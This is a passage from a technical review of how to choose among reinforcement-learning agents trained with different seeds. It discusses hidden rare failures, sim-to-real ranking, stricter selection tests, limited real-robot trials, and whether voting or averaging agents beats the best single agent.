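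No publication seems to make the whole argument, but several make parts of it. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, come closest. They show that a well-trained policy can be unstable in a small fraction of the conditions it has to handle, and that tests may overlook this, which they call "a hidden risk for real-world applications". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, add a point about choice. If many models tie on the ordinary test, a procedure that looks only at that test "will return an arbitrarily chosen predictor". The full argument, reconstructed from such parts, has four steps:

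1. Training leaves each agent with fragile regions.
2. A region that rarely comes up in testing barely lowers an agent's average score.
3. Selection changes which fragile regions a team deploys but repairs none of them.
4. The training method stays as unreliable as before.

Song and colleagues' analysis of simple control systems helps explain why training might leave fragile regions. Suppose a policy has to bring an error $x$ down to zero, and the error changes from one time step to the next according to

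$$x_{t+1} = \big(1 + \Delta t\,(-1 + bk)\big)\,x_t$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the motor, $k$ is how strongly the policy reacts to the error (negative if it pushes back) and $\Delta t$ is the time between actions. The error dies out only if the factor in front of $x_t$ lies between −1 and 1. With $\Delta t = 0.1$ and a weak motor ($b = 1$), a forceful policy with $k = -5$ gives a factor of 0.4 and a gentle policy with $k = -0.5$ gives 0.85, so the forceful policy shrinks the error faster. With a strong motor ($b = 20$), the gentle policy gives −0.1, which cuts the error by 90% at every step, but the forceful one gives −9.1, so it overshoots and the error grows ninefold at every step. If only 1% of training episodes have the strong motor, the forceful policy can still earn the higher average return, and training will favour it.

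Song and colleagues also trained a PPO agent to move a simulated peg until it touched a surface. The agent developed small oscillations and drift of less than half a percent in testing, which would be easy to miss. They do not establish how often this happens in real applications.

### How the better test score can belong to the worse agent

Suppose a team has two agents that control a walking robot. Agent A fails on wet floors, which make up 1% of test episodes but 20% of real use. Agent B fails in a different situation, which makes up 3% of both. Each agent succeeds everywhere else.

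| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in use | Test score | Success in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 99% | 80% |
| B | 3% | 3% | 97% | 97% |

The team selects A and loses 17 percentage points in use. A would have been the right choice if wet floors had made up less than 3% of real use.

More test episodes make this mistake more likely. With 200 episodes per agent, A scores higher than B about 90% of the time, and with 1,000 it does so over 99% of the time. The winner's curse, by contrast, shrinks with more episodes.

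Small tests can also miss a fragile region. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a $0.99^{200}$, or 13%, chance of passing 200 test episodes without failing. If a team tests ten such agents, there is a 76% chance that at least one has a perfect record, and the team will then pick an agent with that record. A perfect record over $n$ episodes shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is 1.5% for 200 episodes.

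### Failures that ordinary testing misses

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how long ordinary testing takes to find rare failures. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing from random starting postures, and any fall counted as a catastrophic failure. Training took just under 300,000 episodes. The median of five trained agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 1,000-episode test of that agent would therefore show no fall 99% of the time, and a test as long as the training would show none about 7% of the time.

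To find falls more efficiently, the team then trained a second network to predict from the starting posture how likely the agent was to fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to supply enough examples, so this network learned from the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent during training. When the team started the finished agent from postures with a high predicted risk, it took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. In a driving task, where hitting a wall counted as failure, the median was 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 with random testing.

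Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. By the end of ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so a team would have had to choose among them at random. With the risk predictor, they found a version over three times as robust as the one they found through ordinary testing. These versions probably resemble each other more than agents trained from separate seeds do.

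The risk predictor works only if the finished agent fails in situations similar to those in which its weaker versions fail. If it does, the weaker agents' failures show where to test the finished agent, and a team that keeps only the top-scoring agent loses that information.

One fall in 110,000 episodes hardly changes an agent's expected return. Such a failure matters if it is very harmful or if the situation that causes it comes up more often in use. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need at least 100 million miles of ordinary test driving to be reasonably confident that its car is safe enough.

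Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, examined how fragile a PPO agent's decisions were in a small grid world, where it had to reach a goal square in an empty room. They changed the agent's position, its direction and the goal's location one step at a time and recorded how far its chosen action stayed the same. The decision to move forward held across 16 connected variations in one situation but only two in another. They also found cases where the agent would have turned into a wall if it had been facing another way, which they call "a flaw hidden by standard evaluation".

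A decision that changes easily can still be correct. In a taxi task, the trained agent's correct decision to pick up a passenger held across only three variations, because the taxi has to be in exactly the right place. Some variations may also never occur in use. Elashkin and Grumberg's method therefore finds decisions worth checking, but does not measure how often an agent fails.

### Equal test scores and unequal performance elsewhere

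Uesato and colleagues' humanoid shows that a single agent can have hidden failures. The argument against selection also depends on agents with similar test scores performing differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues tested this in supervised learning with 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test pictures, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Altering the brightness instead gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

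The classifiers' scores on ordinary pictures barely predicted their scores on damaged ones. D'Amour and colleagues calculated the correlations, and every confidence interval included zero. For someone who needed to classify pixelated pictures, picking the best of the 50 on ordinary pictures would have been close to picking at random.

The formula for noisy scores also covers this problem. If test scores and performance in use both follow bell curves, the champion of $N$ agents has an average lead in use of

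$$\rho\, m_N\,\sigma_U$$

where $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation of performance in use and $\rho$ is its correlation with test scores. When luck in scoring is the only problem, $\rho$ equals $\sqrt{\lambda}$, the square root of the reliability, and more episodes bring it closer to 1. When the test contains the wrong mix of situations, extra episodes cannot raise $\rho$ to 1. If $\rho$ is zero, selection does no better than deploying a random run. If it is negative, as with agents A and B, selection does worse.

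D'Amour and colleagues also found a useful correlation when they tested 30 larger classifiers on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. The rank correlation between ordinary test scores and ObjectNet scores was 0.47, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.71. If we take 0.47 as $\rho$, picking the best of ten on the ordinary test would gain about 0.7 standard deviations on ObjectNet, roughly half the gain from picking on ObjectNet itself.

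Robots that learn by imitation can show the same gap between test scores and behaviour. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports on four policies of one type, SmolVLA, trained with different seeds on the same 200 demonstrations for a low-cost robot arm. Their errors in predicting the actions in unused demonstrations differed by about 1%, but on the real arm they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. The differences between SmolVLA seeds were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.04), but those between seeds of another type of policy, ACT, were not (p = 0.11).

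### The best simulated seed on a real robot

In *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, Wang, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement-learning agents with three seeds in a simulator, then compared their performance there with their performance on real robots. The task was to carry a cube along a path using a three-fingered robot.

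They did this with three training methods. One used a simulator with fixed physics. Another used *domain randomisation*, which changes properties such as friction and mass from episode to episode so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. The last began with fixed physics and finished with domain randomisation. The table shows each agent's penalty for keeping the cube away from its target (lower is better), first in the simulator and then on real robots.

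| Training method | Seed 0 | Seed 123 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | 5,447 / 11,129 | 6,376 / 9,417 | 7,277 / 15,045 |
| Randomised physics | 8,808 / 16,685 | 9,873 / 15,726 | 11,779 / 15,398 |
| Fixed, then randomised | 5,825 / 8,922 | 6,253 / 7,030 | 6,147 / 8,535 |

Seed 0 produced the best agent in the simulator with every training method, but never the best on real robots. With both methods that used randomisation, the seeds ranked in exactly the opposite order on real robots. Wang and colleagues think the fixed-physics agent from seed 0 had overfitted to details of the simulator that real robots do not share.

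With fixed physics, picking seed 0 would still have been slightly better than picking at random. Its real penalty was 735 points below the three-seed average, and picking it would have avoided the much worse seed 200. With either of the other methods, seed 0's real penalty was about 750 points above average. Adding the period of randomisation after fixed-physics training lowered the average real penalty by about 3,700 points, while even a perfect choice among the three seeds would have gained at most about 2,400 points with any one method.

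Three seeds are too few to show that simulated scores are misleading in general. If the rankings in simulation and on real robots were unrelated, there would be a 30% chance that the win
ner in simulation failed to win on real robots in all three comparisons, assuming the comparisons were independent. They were not, because the agents in the last row were further-trained versions of those in the first row.

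An agent that succeeds in simulation could still fail on a real robot. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, some seeds that learned to insert a peg into a hole turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in the simulator, but it required precise timing and an accurate gripper, so it was prone to fail on hardware. A simulated success rate counts such insertions as full successes, so the team chose among its seeds by testing them under added noise.

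### Fragility to small changes in the weights

All the failures above depend on the situation an agent meets, but a tiny change to an agent's network weights can also make it fail in a situation it used to handle. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 600 policies from simulated control tasks. The policies came from three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, with 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. Like SAC, TD3 reuses stored experience and trains a critic.

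For each policy, the team calculated 1,000 alternative training updates from different random batches of data. They applied each update separately to the original policy and ran the result for one episode. The starting position was always the same and neither the simulator nor the policy acted randomly, so any difference in return came from the update. To measure collapses, they used the *left-tail probability*:

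$$\text{LTP} = P\big(0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mode}(Y)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the return after one update and $\text{mode}(Y)$ is its most common value. The measure is the share of updates that leave the policy with less than half its usual return.

Policies with similar average returns after an update differed greatly in how much those returns varied. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of updates caused a collapse. In a simulated two-legged walking task, policies that collapsed usually walked just like the successful ones until a sudden misstep ended the episode. Rahn and colleagues also compared two SAC policies with similar returns for a one-legged hopper. One moved in a fast, curved gait and often failed after an update, while the other stayed upright and was much more stable.

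Rahn and colleagues reduced the problem by checking each update before accepting it. Their procedure samples the returns that further updates would produce and rejects the new weights if the worst of those returns have dropped too far. This lowered the left-tail probability within 40 updates, but it requires many extra episodes.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried a remedy for PPO that takes less compute. They replaced its critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, and they penalised distributions with frequent extreme values. They trained ten seeds on each of four tasks for 60 million steps and measured the standard deviation of returns after single updates.

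| Task | Ordinary PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Penalising extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by 75% on Walker2D while returns stayed comparable, but it made HalfCheetah less stable. Jabs and colleagues think this is because PPO's ordinary critic already tracked the returns well on HalfCheetah. The correlation between the variation in the critic's predictions and the variation in actual returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.20 on Walker2D. Four tasks are not enough to confirm that explanation.

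Fragility to weight changes matters less once a team has frozen its chosen agent's weights. If the last update was a bad one, testing can reveal it, since the tested weights are the ones the team will deploy. The problem returns if the team continues training on a real robot, and it might also arise if they round the weights to make the network run faster. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies that withstand updates may also handle unexpected disturbances in use better. The hopper's unstable gait makes this plausible, but they did not test it.

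### What selection removes and what it leaves

Picking the best of several agents can hide failures, but it also nearly always screens out runs that failed outright, such as those in Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum experiment. Those runs still count as failures, but nobody has to use the agents they produced.

Selection can also avoid fragile regions if the test includes them often enough. If wet floors made up 20% of both test episodes and use, agent A would score 80% and the team would pick B. B would still fail in its own 3% of situations, but the team would have avoided A's failures on wet floors without repairing either agent.

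Where test scores are unrelated to performance in use, the agent with the highest score is no more fragile than an agent from a single run, but its score gives what Uesato and colleagues call "a false sense of safety". Picking the top scorer makes the deployed agent worse only when higher-scoring agents tend to be more fragile. Wang and colleagues found a hint of this pattern across three seeds, while D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak or uncertain correlations and one clearly positive one.

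Picking the best agent does not make the training method more reliable, though that matters more to some teams than to others. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats variation across training runs and variation across episodes of one finished policy as separate quantities. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which studies agents that protect computer networks, also measures them separately, and describes consistent training as a way to find the best agents with fewer runs. On this view, unreliable training takes more computing time but does not necessarily make the deployed agent unreliable.

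Picking the best agent is reasonable for a team that trains once and tests the chosen agent thoroughly. A team that retrains regularly has to repeat the testing each time, because the new agent may fail in situations that the old one handled. Selection doesn't help with a failure that every run shares. If the simulator contains no wet floors and all ten agents slip on them, combining the agents by vote would not prevent the slip either, so the team has to change the training.

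## Can a tougher test pick out the robust agent?

An agent with hidden failures can have the highest average return, so some researchers select agents by other criteria. They penalise uneven returns, disturb the agent during testing, assume that the simulator is wrong in an unfavourable way, or run trials on the real machine. They still deploy only one agent, so these methods help only if the new score predicts performance in use better than the average return does.

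### Subtracting a penalty for uneven returns

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose ranking policies by a *lower confidence bound*:

$$\text{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the policy's average return over the test episodes, and $\sigma_\pi$ measures how much its return varies between episodes. The user chooses the weight $\alpha$, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary selection by average return. The paper's example compares two robots with the same average return. One cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the rest, while the other cooks a decent breakfast every day. Many users would prefer the second robot, and a positive $\alpha$ is meant to express that preference.

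Whether a penalty on spread picks out the robust agent depends on how spread is measured. Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their median. They chose it because a few outlying episodes barely affect it, but here the outliers are the failures. If more than half of the episodes have the same return, the median absolute deviation is zero, whatever happens in the others. A robot that usually makes superb breakfasts, all earning the same return, but sometimes burns the eggs would get no penalty, and it would beat a steady robot whose breakfasts vary slightly.

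The standard deviation separates the two pendulum agents better than the median absolute deviation does. Both agents have an expected return of 900, but the erratic one collects either 1,000 or nothing, so its standard deviation is 300. With $\alpha = 1$, the erratic agent scores 600 and the steady agent 900. With the median absolute deviation, both score 900. For small numbers of episodes, Flageat and colleagues also recommend replacing the average with the median, which would put the erratic agent ahead by 1,000 to 900.

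Even the standard deviation adds no information if each episode either succeeds or fails. An agent with success rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which shrinks as $p$ rises above 50%. Among agents that succeed more than half the time, the one with the highest success rate therefore also has the smallest penalty, so the ranking is the same for every $\alpha$. The agent that slips on wet floors would still rank first, because wet floors made up only 1% of its test.

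Flageat and colleagues used the rule to compare algorithms, with ten seeds per algorithm and 256 episodes per policy. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, with random starting positions, SAC had a typical return of 7,269 and a spread, measured by median absolute deviation, of 1.7 points. Evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network's weights and move towards those that raise the return, had a typical return of 5,306 and a spread of 0.3. The ranking reverses only if $\alpha$ exceeds about 1,400, which means a user would have to be willing to give up 1,400 points of typical return to remove one point of spread. When the researchers added noise to the actions, SAC's spread rose to 119 points, and an $\alpha$ of about 20 was enough to reverse the ranking. A sensible $\alpha$ therefore depends heavily on the task and the scale of the returns.

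### Disturbing the agent during the test

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* used a noise test to avoid seeds whose policies turned a peg by dropping and catching it. The test added random noise to each policy's actions in the simulator, and the policy with the highest success rate was selected. Small errors should hurt the drop-and-catch method more than a steadier one.

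There is little evidence that this works. The paper states that success under noise "correlates well with real-world performance" but gives no correlation coefficient, number of seeds or noise level. It also gives no real-world results for the seeds that were not selected. A second policy controlled the real robot, because the selected policy needs the exact positions of objects, which the simulator supplies. The team used 80,000 simulated episodes to train the second policy to imitate the selected one from camera images, so a good result on the robot depends on both policies.

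The team's success rates show how far simulation and reality can differ:

| Task | Original policy, simulated | Camera policy, simulated | Camera policy, real | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% | 41 |
| Screwing in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% | 55 |
| Inserting a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% | 52 |

The camera policy for the drawer did best in the simulator and worst on the robot, which shows why the team wanted a better measure than ordinary success in simulation. But these figures compare tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the noise test ranked the seeds of any one task correctly.

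Action noise is a good substitute for real errors only if it has similar effects. If the noise changes randomly at every step, many of the errors cancel out, but a real joint with more friction than the simulated one pushes the arm off course in the same direction every time. An agent could therefore pass the noise test and still be unable to cope with a constant error. After calibration, the simulated joint angles still differed from the real ones by almost two degrees, and the team blames small control errors of this kind for failures on the drawer task.

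*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) instead compares policies by their safe operating region, the range of conditions in which statistical testing indicates that they remain safe. A quadrotor policy from early in training followed its route more accurately at first than the final policy, but its aggressive manoeuvres then made it crash in a more detailed simulator. The final policy had a larger safe region and did not crash. It had also trained for longer, so this comparison alone cannot show that it avoided crashing because of its larger safe region.

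### Assuming the worst about the simulator

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, allow for simulator errors without specifying what they are. They record how often a policy meets each situation in simulation, then calculate how low its average reward could fall if those frequencies changed by a limited amount:

$$\min_{\rho}\ \sum_s \psi(s)\,\rho(s)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s \rho(s) = 1,\quad 0 \le \rho(s) \le 1,\quad \sum_s \left(\frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - \rho(s)\right) \le k$$

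Here $\psi(s)$ is the reward in situation $s$, $q(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends there in simulation, and $\rho(s)$ is the share in the imagined worse world. The constant $k$ limits how far $\rho$ may move from $q$. The last constraint also keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at or below $k$. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the true minimum. The policy with the highest minimum ranks first.

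Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 in 90% of the time steps and 0 otherwise. Raising the share of zeros from 10% to 30% makes the left side of the last constraint $0.7^2/0.9 + 0.3^2/0.1 - 1 \approx 0.44$. With $k = 0.44$, the policy's score is therefore 0.7 instead of 0.9.

When $k$ is small enough that no $\rho(s)$ reaches zero, the minimum has a simple form:

$$\text{worst-case reward} = \mathbb{E}_q[\psi] - \sqrt{k}\;\text{SD}_q(\psi)$$

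where $\text{SD}_q(\psi)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. In the example, this is $0.9 - 0.667 \times 0.3 = 0.7$. This is a lower confidence bound with $\alpha = \sqrt{k}$, except that the spread is between moments and not between episodes. A policy whose reward rises and falls in the same way in every episode would pay a penalty even though its return never changes.

Khor and Weng claim to prove that, for any $k$, this ranking is at least as likely to match reality as the plain simulated ranking, but the first two steps of their proof fail. They first state that the worst-case reweighting never raises the variance of the reward, but in the example it does. A reward that is either 0 or 1 and has mean $m$ has variance $m(1-m)$, so moving the mean from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.21. They then treat a smaller upper limit on an error as proof that the error itself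 is smaller.

The conclusion is also false. Suppose the simulator is exactly right, policy A always earns 0.75, and policy B earns 1 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. B averages 0.8, so plain simulation correctly ranks it first. With $k = 0.04$, B's worst-case reward is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72$, so the new method ranks it below A. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer that ranking, but it predicts average reward less well. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

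Khor and Weng took saved policies from two training runs with different seeds and ran them on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They compared several simulated rankings of the policies with the ranking on the real robot. In one test the robot stepped in place, and in the other it walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order as on the real robot, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

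| Real test and reward | Policies | Plain simulation | Worst-case ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place, full reward | 13 | Below 0.25 | Up to 0.55 |
| Uneven ground, full reward | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uneven ground, stability only, simulated without disturbances | 5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Uneven ground, stability only, simulated with disturbances | 5 | −0.3 | Up to 0.9 |

The worst-case ranking matched or beat the plain one in every row, which is encouraging. But a correlation of 0.55 among 13 policies is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05), and a random ordering of five policies reaches 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. Both correlations are also the best results over a range of values for $k$. Khor and Weng have no method for choosing $k$ before the real tests, so another team should expect a weaker correlation.

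Their experiments also show that a tougher test can be a worse guide to real performance. For each policy, they trained an attacker that pushed the simulated robot's joints and body to make it fail. Rankings under attack matched the real-world rankings slightly less well than rankings from undisturbed simulation did. The attacks put the robot into situations unlike those in the laboratory.

Reweighting avoids that problem because it uses only situations from the simulation, but this also limits what it can detect. If a situation never came up in the simulation, such as a wet floor, $q(s)$ is zero and the constraint forces $\rho(s)$ to be zero too, so the worst case cannot include it.

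### How little ten real trials reveal

Trials on the real machine avoid guesses about the simulator, but they take time and supervision. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers trained each method with 30 seeds in simulation but tried only one seed per method on a real robot arm. They chose the seed with the median simulated reward, as a typical example of the method, and tested it on 50 target positions. With one seed per method, even a significant difference across the targets is evidence only about those policies.

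Two studies of a low-cost robot arm measured how much a small number of real trials can reveal. Their policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the arithmetic of success rates is the same. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy to put a green ball in a basket and tested each trained model on the same ten ball placements.

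On twelve occasions, Cowling tested a model on ten placements and later retested it on the same ten. The two success counts differed by an average of 2.0 out of ten. The outcome changed on 40 of the 120 placements, close to the 44 expected if every attempt were an independent draw. One model succeeded seven times in the first test and only two times in the retest six days later. Cowling estimates the uncertainty of a single ten-trial result at about ±25 percentage points and concludes that chance is an unlikely explanation only when two results differ by about six successes or more.

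Four SmolVLA policies, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten trials. That is more variation than chance would usually produce (p = 0.02), although this was one of 20 such comparisons. Cowling found no clear difference between seeds for two of the other policy types, ACT and π0.5.

Ten trials per seed can still help in choosing between seeds. If one seed has a true success rate of 60% and another 80%, picking the one with more successes, and tossing a coin after a tie, finds the better seed about 84% of the time. If the true rates are 60% and 70%, this falls to about 68%. However, the winner's curse remains, so the chosen seed's score tends to overstate its true rate. If four seeds all have a true rate of 60%, the highest-scoring one would succeed in 7.6 of ten trials on average.

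An easier option is to compare policies on recorded data. Cowling's second study, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured how accurately each model predicted the human's actions in 25 demonstrations not used in training. SmolVLA seeds with almost equal errors differed widely in how often the arm started moving. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, the error had no detectable relationship with success on the real robot for any type of policy.

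Testing on the recordings could not detect the most common failure, in which the arm never starts moving, because the human eventually moved the arm in every demonstration. Most demonstrations also began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, when the correct prediction was to stay still, so a model that never starts would do well on those frames. When Cowling counted only the trials in which SmolVLA's arm started moving, lower prediction error went with higher success (rank correlation −0.81 across all amounts of training data).

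Teams usually score reinforcement-learning agents by running them, so an agent that never moves would get a low return. The same problem arises if they score agents on recorded data alone.

### Giving more trials to the promising candidates

A team with few real trials doesn't have to divide them equally among the candidates. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) decide after each trial which policy to run next. They aim to minimise regret, the gap in expected return between the best candidate and the one they finally recommend.

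Their method starts with a rough estimate of every policy's return, calculated from recorded data by a critic. It then measures how similarly the policies act. For two policies, it compares their chosen actions in the same recorded situations and averages the distance between them, $\bar d$. The assumed correlation between their expected returns is

$$\exp\left(-\bar d/\ell\right)$$

where $\ell$ is a scale fitted to the data. Policies that act identically have a correlation of 1, and at $\bar d = \ell$ it is 0.37. When one policy does better than expected in a real trial, the estimates for similar policies rise as well, so the team learns about policies it has not run.

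The next trial goes to the policy with the highest value of

$$m_k + \sqrt{\beta}\,s_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the current estimate for policy $k$, $s_k$ is its uncertainty and $\beta$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. With $\beta = 1$, a policy estimated at 65 ± 15 would be tested before one at 70 ± 5, because it has a better chance of being excellent. Flageat and colleagues subtract a spread where this formula adds one, but theirs is the variation in a policy's returns, which more testing does not reduce, while $s_k$ is uncertainty about the average and shrinks with more trials. When the trials run out, the team recommends the policy with the highest $m_k$.

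Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated tasks with up to 256 candidate policies each. It quickly reached lower regret than relying on the recorded data alone or spreading trials evenly and judging each policy separately. DeepMind's *Active offline policy selection* (2022) reports an experiment on real robots in which the method chose among 20 policies. It found one with almost no regret in the time existing procedures needed to evaluate two.

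Those savings may be smaller when the candidates differ only in their seeds. The simulated candidates came from several algorithms, settings and training lengths, and policies from the same algorithm tended to act alike, which gave the method clear groups to learn from. The method could also misjudge two seeds that act almost identically in the recorded situations but differ at one decisive moment, since it would predict similar returns for both. It still selects for the highest average return, so it would miss a rare failure that does not occur in the few real trials.

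Simulated trials can also reduce the number of real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run $n$ trials both on the robot and in a matching simulation, then add $N$ trials in simulation only. The simplest version of their estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

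where $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ or $f_j$ a simulated one. The first term is the simulated average, and the second corrects it by the average gap between reality and simulation. This removes the simulator's bias on average, even if the simulator is consistently too generous, but every policy under comparison needs its own paired trials.

Badithela and colleagues tested two imitation-learned policies and found that, with 60 paired trials, the number of real trials saved depended on how well simulated scores predicted real ones. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72 and the method saved just over 25% of the real trials needed for the same precision. For the other, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%. When they removed a difficult starting position from the second policy's test, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials, even with more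 than 2,000 simulated ones.

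## When should voting or averaging beat the best single agent?

Most ways of combining trained agents are *ensembles*, which keep the agents separate and compute each action from several of them. To be justified, an ensemble has to beat its best member, not just the average one, because a team can always deploy its best agent alone.

### Drawing one agent at random for each episode

The simplest combination picks a member at random when an episode begins and lets it act until the end. Chourasia and Singla (2019), in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, match ways of combining agents with election rules, and this one corresponds to a lottery in which one randomly drawn voter decides. Its expected return is the members' average:

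$$J_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\pi_i) \le \max_i J(\pi_i)$$

Choosing an agent at random for each episode never beats the best agent on expected return, because the result is an average of the agents' expected returns. For example, if five pendulum agents have expected returns of 900, 880, 850, 820 and 0, choosing among them with equal probability gives an expected return of 690.

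Drawing one of $N$ independently trained agents at random for each episode makes the outcome of a deployment depend less on luck. The variance of expected return across deployments falls from $\sigma_T^2$ for a single randomly chosen run to $\sigma_T^2/N$ for the mix. If 30% of runs fail, a mix of five is useless only when all five failed (0.24% of mixes), but 83% of mixes contain at least one failed agent and so fail in at least a fifth of their episodes.

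The mix also spreads failures across situations. Suppose each of five agents always fails from its own 2% of starting angles, with no overlap. Each agent succeeds in 98% of episodes, and so does the mix. But from an angle where one agent always fails, the mix fails only one time in five. This helps if the system can try again after a failure, because the next draw will probably pick a different agent.

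### Majority voting

A vote can do better than every member because members that are right can outvote one that is wrong. Suppose an episode contains 20 critical decisions, each with one right and one wrong option, and a single wrong choice ruins the episode. An agent that errs on 10% of these decisions fails in 88% of episodes ($1 - 0.9^{20}$).

Now let five such agents vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on a given decision with probability

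$$q = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{5-k} = 0.0086$$

and the vote fails in $1 - (1-q)^{20}$, or 16%, of episodes. A champion that errs on only 5% of decisions still fails in 64%. To beat the vote, the champion's error rate would have to be below about 0.86%, roughly a twelfth of the average member's.

This result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that on two of the 20 decisions, all five agents always make the same choice, right or wrong. On those two decisions the five votes count as one, and the vote fails in 31% of episodes ($1 - 0.9^2(1-q)^{18}$). A champion with an error rate below about 1.8% per decision would fail less often.

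| Agents voting | Failed episodes, independent errors | Failed episodes, errors shared on two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 43% | 51% |
| 5 | 16% | 31% |
| 9 | 2% | 20% |

Adding voters drives the failure rate towards zero if all errors are independent. But with two shared decisions, the rate cannot fall below 19%, however many agents vote.

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces the basic idea to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If jurors decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. The effect reverses when jurors are usually wrong. If five agents each err independently 60% of the time, their majority errs 68% of the time.

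An average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much voting helps. Suppose half of the decisions are easy and half are hard, and each agent errs on 5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. A single agent then errs on 32.5% overall. A vote of five agents almost eliminates errors on the easy half but adds errors on the hard half, so it errs on 34% overall. If every decision had an error rate of 32.5%, the same vote would err on only 20%.

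A majority vote can make more mistakes than any of its members. Suppose three agents face the same 30 decisions. All three are right on 27 of them, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three. Each agent makes two mistakes, but the vote makes three. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) notes that, in the worst case, a majority vote has twice the average error rate of its members.

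Theisen and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call *competence*. Roughly, situations in which a minority of members err must be at least as common as those in which a similarly sized minority is right. They prove that a competent ensemble is never worse than its average member, and they found the condition met in all the image, text and other classification tasks they tested. For decisions with two options, they also prove that

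$$\frac{D}{L} - 1 \;\le\; \frac{L - L_{\text{vote}}}{L} \;\le\; \frac{D}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the members' average error rate, $L_{\text{vote}}$ is the error rate of the vote, and $D$ is the probability that two randomly drawn members disagree. The middle term is the share of errors that voting removes. If members err on 10% of decisions but disagree on only 2%, voting can remove at most a fifth of the errors, so training more agents would help little.

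In the example with five independent agents, $D$ is 14.4%, counting draws that pick the same agent twice. The formula guarantees a reduction of at least 44% relative to the average member, and the actual reduction is 91%. But no general theorem guarantees that a vote beats the best member, since one member may be far better than the rest.

### Averaging actions

Voting suits tasks with a short list of actions. In a pendulum task, where the action is a torque, five agents will almost never output exactly the same number, so an ensemble usually averages their outputs instead.

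Suppose the best action in some situation is $a^*$, member $i$ chooses $a_i$, and the members' average is $\bar a$. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the error of the average:

$$a_i - a^* = (a_i - \bar a) + (\bar a - a^*)$$

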